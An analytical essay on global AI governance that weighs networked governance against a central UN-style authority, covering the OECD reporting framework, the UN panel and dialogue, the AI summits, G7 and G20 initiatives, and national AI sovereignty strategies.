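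Version 2.0 opened participation to more types of organizations, but it is less clear that it opened participation to more countries. Its pilot rules still required organizations to be based in an eligible jurisdiction. No organization from the 13 excluded countries had appeared on the list by the end of November.

### Anchors and hooks

A voluntary report is more useful to a company if it can reuse the work elsewhere. Participants in a 2026 dialogue of the Forum for Cooperation on AI discussed links that would allow this, calling them "anchors and hooks". The anchor seems to be a shared international text, and the hooks are provisions in national laws or policies that connect to it. The forum's summary records the participants' views, not necessarily Kerry's. In January, Plonk had similarly encouraged governments to use the Reporting Framework in their own policies instead of inventing new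 voluntary schemes.

Many companies that file reports also have to comply with the EU AI Act. In June 2026 CeSIA, a French AI safety center, compared version 2.0 with the act and with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. According to the OECD's *Bridging frameworks* (2026), 80 percent of the questions dealt with matters that the EU rules also cover. Of those, 58 percent aligned strongly or partially with the EU requirements, or a little under half of the whole questionnaire.

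The overlap is most useful to companies that have already done the work to comply with EU law, since they can reuse the same evidence in the questionnaire. CeSIA's figures measure how much of the questionnaire EU law covers, not how much of the law a completed questionnaire would satisfy. The OECD warns that taking part does not amount to compliance with any other framework.

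## Kerry's case for a network instead of a central authority

Kerry set out the case for networked governance most fully in the *Network architecture* paper of February 2025, which he wrote with Joshua Meltzer, Andrea Renda and Andrew Wyckoff, a former OECD director. They were responding to calls from UN Secretary-General António Guterres and three OpenAI founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, for a single world body to regulate the most powerful AI. It would be modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Kerry and his co-authors think such consolidation is premature and want many bodies to go on sharing the work as a "network of networks".

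### The argument in four steps

Kerry and his coauthors begin their argument with how little anyone knows about advanced AI. The companies that built large language models were surprised by how well the models could write code. A model can also gain abilities after release, when other people train it further on their own data. A rule written for this year's models may therefore fit next year's models poorly, so they want bodies that can revise their work quickly.

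Kerry and his co-authors argue that no single body could have enough knowledge or reach to govern AI. A few companies hold much of the information about leading models, so regulators depend on those companies and on outside researchers. Governance also depends on other groups, such as engineers who write technical standards, and development banks and aid agencies that help pay for AI infrastructure in poorer countries.

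The United States and China both treat AI as a strategic technology. Each supported the other's 2024 resolution on AI in the UN General Assembly, but the authors describe their direct cooperation as "tentative and narrow". They expect allies to agree sooner and on more than a group that includes both powers, so they would begin with a small core of governments and add others later. Which governments form the core depends on the subject. For military AI it has to be the United States and China, because no wider agreement is possible without them.

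Small groups may agree sooner because they contain fewer pairs of members that might disagree. A group of n countries contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so seven countries form 21 pairs, while the UN's 193 members form 18,528. This calculation, which does not come from Kerry and colleagues, exaggerates the difficulty, since UN members often negotiate in blocs and many pairs have no quarrel over AI. Although more pairs make a treaty harder to negotiate, they also give information more routes to travel. Kerry and colleagues cite Metcalfe's Law, a rule of thumb that a network's value grows with the square of its connection points, as a reason to link many bodies together.

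Finally, if one body in a network stalls, others can carry on. Where their work overlaps, governments can see which approach does better. The authors call these overlaps "natural experiments".

Together the four steps make a good case against one organization that does everything, but a weaker one against a central body with a single job, such as inspecting the most dangerous systems. Having several bodies protects against the failure of any one of them, but the risk of some harms depends on the least careful developer. If a company outside every scheme releases a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, the schemes will not have prevented it, however well they work for other companies.

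### How far the internet comparison goes

Kerry and his co-authors take as their model the internet, which has no central governing body. A loose collection of organizations maintains the technical rules that let traffic cross networks. One of them, the nonprofit Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), manages domain names and numerical addresses. The US government oversaw ICANN at first, then gave up its role under a plan that made ICANN's board accountable to the internet's "stakeholders". Kerry worked on this change, first in government and then at a law firm advising on the plan, so he knows ICANN well and is invested in its success.

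Kerry and his co-authors take ICANN as evidence that companies, engineers and users can govern a technical system across borders for a long time. They acknowledge that AI raises many more public policy questions than domain names do, and would give policymakers a larger role. They also caution that the internet's network effects helped harmful information spread, and that engineers had to add security and privacy protections to systems already in use.

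That caution is more serious for AI than the paper acknowledges. Fixing a problem after the fact is tolerable when the damage is a stolen password, but much less so when it is a pandemic. Internet providers also have good reason to comply with the shared address system without a regulator, because ignoring it would cut their customers off from other networks, but an AI company that ignores a voluntary safety code can keep selling its product.

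ICANN is an odd example of decentralization, because nearly everyone relies on it to keep domain names unique. The internet combines a wide network with a central coordinator for one narrow function, and AI governance could do the same.

### The dispute over the UN

Kerry had been making this argument to the UN for a year. Guterres appointed an advisory body on AI in 2023, and its interim report that December concluded that the world needed a "global governance framework". In *Should the UN govern global AI?*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2024) welcomed the body's call for an approach that was "agile, networked, flexible". They considered the UN essential because it can bring together more countries than the G7 or the OECD. But they did not want a single governing body to be the goal "within the foreseeable future", noting that organizations like the IAEA took decades and international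 treaties to establish.

Kerry became more critical in August 2024, after a draft of the final report leaked. Writing alone, he objected that the advisory body now wanted to place the UN Secretariat over work others were already doing. The draft proposed a policy forum for member states, an exchange to evaluate technical standards, and a fund to pay for access to AI and for tools to test governance methods.

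Kerry's main distinction is between global cooperation and global governance. Cooperation means governments working together on cross-border problems, in whatever groups suit the problem. Global governance, as he uses the term here, means comprehensive rules for the whole world. He accepts that AI requires international cooperation, but thinks the advisory body never established why it requires global governance.

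The advisory body's best-known evidence was a count of membership in seven major AI initiatives outside the UN. Only the G7 countries belonged to all seven, and 118 countries belonged to none. Kerry answered that countries had also participated indirectly, and that every UN member had taken part in adopting UNESCO's recommendations on AI ethics. Still, 118 countries are about three-fifths of the UN's membership, and indirect participation gives a government little control over the text.

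Kerry also complained that the draft did not identify which tasks in managing AI's risks nobody was doing. The complaint is fair, but such gaps exist. No worldwide body has the power to inspect an AI company, and the OECD publishes company reports without checking them.

Kerry thinks the UN should concentrate on spreading access to AI and the skills to use it, where its near-universal membership is a clear advantage. In his view, a UN AI office could coordinate the organization's agencies and consult outsiders, but it should be "a facilitator rather than a policymaker". UN members moved partway towards this position in September 2024, when they adopted the Global Digital Compact. Kerry and colleagues note that the compact left out both a proposed fund managed by the Secretariat and a new UN body to coordinate standards.

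### The case for a central body

Supporters of a stronger UN role point to the concentration of power over AI. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, January 2026) cites UN figures showing that American and Chinese companies run more than 90 percent of the data centers that other organizations use for AI work. More than 150 countries have no such centers. Camelli and de Mooij argue that rules written by small clubs will reflect the interests of the few who already dominate the technology. They say only the UN can bring all the affected governments into one forum with the companies and civil society.

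Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, prefer many institutions to one for reasons close to Kerry's, but discuss the drawbacks more frankly. Without a central authority, efforts can overlap in some places and leave important work undone in others, and governments become harder to hold to account. Dissatisfied countries can move to a friendlier forum or create a rival one. The China-backed World AI Cooperation Organisation looks like an example.

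These points, together with the danger from the least careful developer, make a strong case for central authority over a few extreme risks. A world inspectorate could apply the same minimum rules everywhere, so no company or government would gain by lowering its standards.

Kerry's best reply is the practical one that a world inspectorate would need the consent of both the United States and China, and the United States has refused. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, told the Security Council that his government rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", as Klare (2025) reported in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. This makes a central authority very unlikely for now, but it doesn't show that a network can control the same risks.

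There is a middle position between a network and a central authority. Camelli and de Mooij write that work on climate change advanced only when governments combined scattered efforts into a single agreement, while Klein and Patrick use climate change as an example of many institutions working side by side. Both descriptions are accurate, since a central UN treaty coexists with scientific panels, funds, development banks and coalitions of cities. For AI, Camelli and de Mooij propose a "roadmap" with six annexes, including a common framework for testing the most advanced models, and leave the choice of permanent institutions for later.

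### What the UN has since set up

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess evidence, and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The dialogue brings governments, companies and researchers together for two days but does not negotiate treaties. The UN opened it at a meeting in New York in September 2025, then scheduled the first full session for Geneva in July 2026 and the next for May 2027. According to Camelli and de Mooij, the dialogue received no new money from the regular UN budget.

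These bodies are much closer to Kerry's facilitator than to the IAEA. They can inform national rules and point out gaps, but they cannot make anyone fill them.

### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

A separate series of AI summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, where China joined 27 other countries in a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. Britain, the United States, Japan, South Korea, Canada and France later established or announced AI safety institutes, public bodies that test models and study their dangers. In November 2024, several governments launched a network to connect this work.

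The institutes are probably Kerry's best example outside the G7. Governments built them within months, without a treaty, and each could try its own methods. China had a smaller part. The summits brought it into discussions about safety, but it did not join the declaration at the next summit, in Seoul in 2024. It instead set up its own network of universities and research institutes, separate from the democracies' arrangements.

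The summits also drifted away from safety. In Brookings' *What to expect from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), a podcast recorded before the New Delhi summit that February, Kerry said the larger Paris summit of 2025 had started a shift towards "deployment and diffusion". He described existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival, as important but "somewhat abstract and longer term". He said many countries mainly wanted to know how to get access to AI and benefit from it.

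The change made the summits more relevant to countries that had played little part at Bletchley, and India was the first host in the developing world. But the change also exposed a weakness in networked governance, because each host chooses the agenda and no one has to finish what an earlier host began. By Kerry's reasoning, other bodies should then take over the neglected work. The safety institutes did continue, but Britain and the United States both dropped "safety" from the names of theirs in 2025.

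### The G7 in 2025 and 2026

The G7 was an obvious candidate to take up the work, but its 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, focused on economic growth. The leaders promised a competition to speed up governments' use of AI and a plan to help smaller businesses adopt it. In *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, Shamir and Khullar (2025) criticized the summit for largely neglecting the safety of the most advanced models. They wanted joint research on dangerous capabilities, shared intelligence on AI-enabled attacks, and a disclosure process that built on the Hiroshima code.

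Shamir and Khullar agree with Kerry that the G7 is well placed to act, but criticize it for not acting. This suggests that small size and shared values make agreement easier but do not make governments want it. Some evidence does support Kerry's claim about resilience. The OECD kept running the Reporting Framework and revised it the following year, even though the G7's leaders had turned to other matters.

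AI safety came up again at the 2026 summit in Évian, France, where company executives joined the leaders for lunch on June 17. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, which relies partly on anonymous sources, reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted Washington to lead a coalition on international rules and standards. Altman proposed a forum to set accepted testing standards. The meeting produced no binding commitments.

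A coalition under American leadership would in some ways follow Kerry's program, with democracies moving first and industry contributing its expertise. But it would have a government at its head, and Kerry wants no member of the network to have authority over the others. The US government had already shown its power on June 12, when it imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, citing national security, and the company disabled them worldwide to comply.

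Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, urged the G7 to accept the idea with changes. In Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), he called for governments and civil society to write the standards with the companies, and for penalties when companies break them. His precedent is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989 to write standards against money laundering. It can blacklist countries that do not comply, which makes it harder for them to do business in financial markets.

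This example complicates the choice between voluntary networks and a world authority, since a small group created rules with real force far beyond its own members. It would fit Kerry's account of the G7 as an incubator, but it would strengthen the complaint about legitimacy, because governments that did not write the standards would face penalties as well as invitations to support them.

### A British turn to the G20

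Britain is now taking the issue to the G20, a larger group that includes China. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He wants a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reported that the compact would cover human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. Britain plans to seek this agreement before introducing its own AI law.

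The British government has reason to act quickly. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), its AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nothing reliably proves they will work on more powerful systems. This is in some tension with Kerry's description, nine months earlier, of the gravest risks as longer-term.

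Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI sovereignty possible?*, call the G20 a difficult place to develop detailed AI policy because its members' interests differ widely. On that view, Britain can expect the compact to contain broad principles at best. But the 2025 paper's reasoning about military AI also applies to the compact. If both American and Chinese companies could build systems that escape human control, an agreement among democracies would leave out one of the two countries it most needs. Including China might therefore be worth settling for a less detailed text.

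### The pull of national sovereignty

Some governments doubt they should depend on a network. Tanner and colleagues define AI sovereignty as a range of strategies for making independent decisions about critical AI infrastructure. Governments pursue it for security, economic gain, and systems that work in their own languages and under their own laws. Singapore, for instance, put about $52 million into models for Southeast Asian languages. In the February podcast, Kerry acknowledged a tension between such efforts and interoperability, since national systems may not work together.

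Tanner and colleagues conclude that almost no country could control everything AI requires, from minerals and energy to chips, data centers, data and models. Europe uses about 20 percent of the world's microchips but makes only 9 percent. Even the United States imports nearly all of its critical minerals and relies on Taiwan for advanced chips, while China, the country closest to self-sufficiency, has limited access to the best chips. Carnegie Endowment (2026) likewise judged self-sufficiency impossible for most countries. Carnegie's agreement is useful because Brookings' technology donors, which also include the chipmaker TSMC, could lose business if governments bought domestic alternatives.

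Their answer is "managed interdependence". A government should examine each layer of AI production and ask four questions:

- Would a disruption here hold up everything else?
- Can policy improve the country's position within about three to five years?
- Are there real alternatives to the present supplier?
- Where dependence is unavoidable, can contracts, extra suppliers or technical design reduce the danger?

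For most countries, this suggests developing applications suited to local needs and relying on partnerships for the rest. The paper advises the United States to sell separate components adapted to each customer, rather than a complete "American AI stack", and to stop talking of dominance. Customers have other options. People downloaded Chinese models 818 million times from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, compared with 601 million times for American ones. The paper also suggests that the EU build computing centers where energy is cheap instead of spreading them across every member state, and use foreign technology where it is better, while making sure it can switch suppliers.

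This advice is sensible for dealing with shortages and overpriced suppliers. It is less helpful when a friendly government deliberately cuts off access, and the authors note that contractual safeguards have limits under geopolitical stress. According to *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*, the American order of June 2026 covered all foreign nationals and reportedly extended to Britain's AI Security Institute, which had been evaluating the two Anthropic models. A second supplier would not have helped the institute, because no other company could provide those models.
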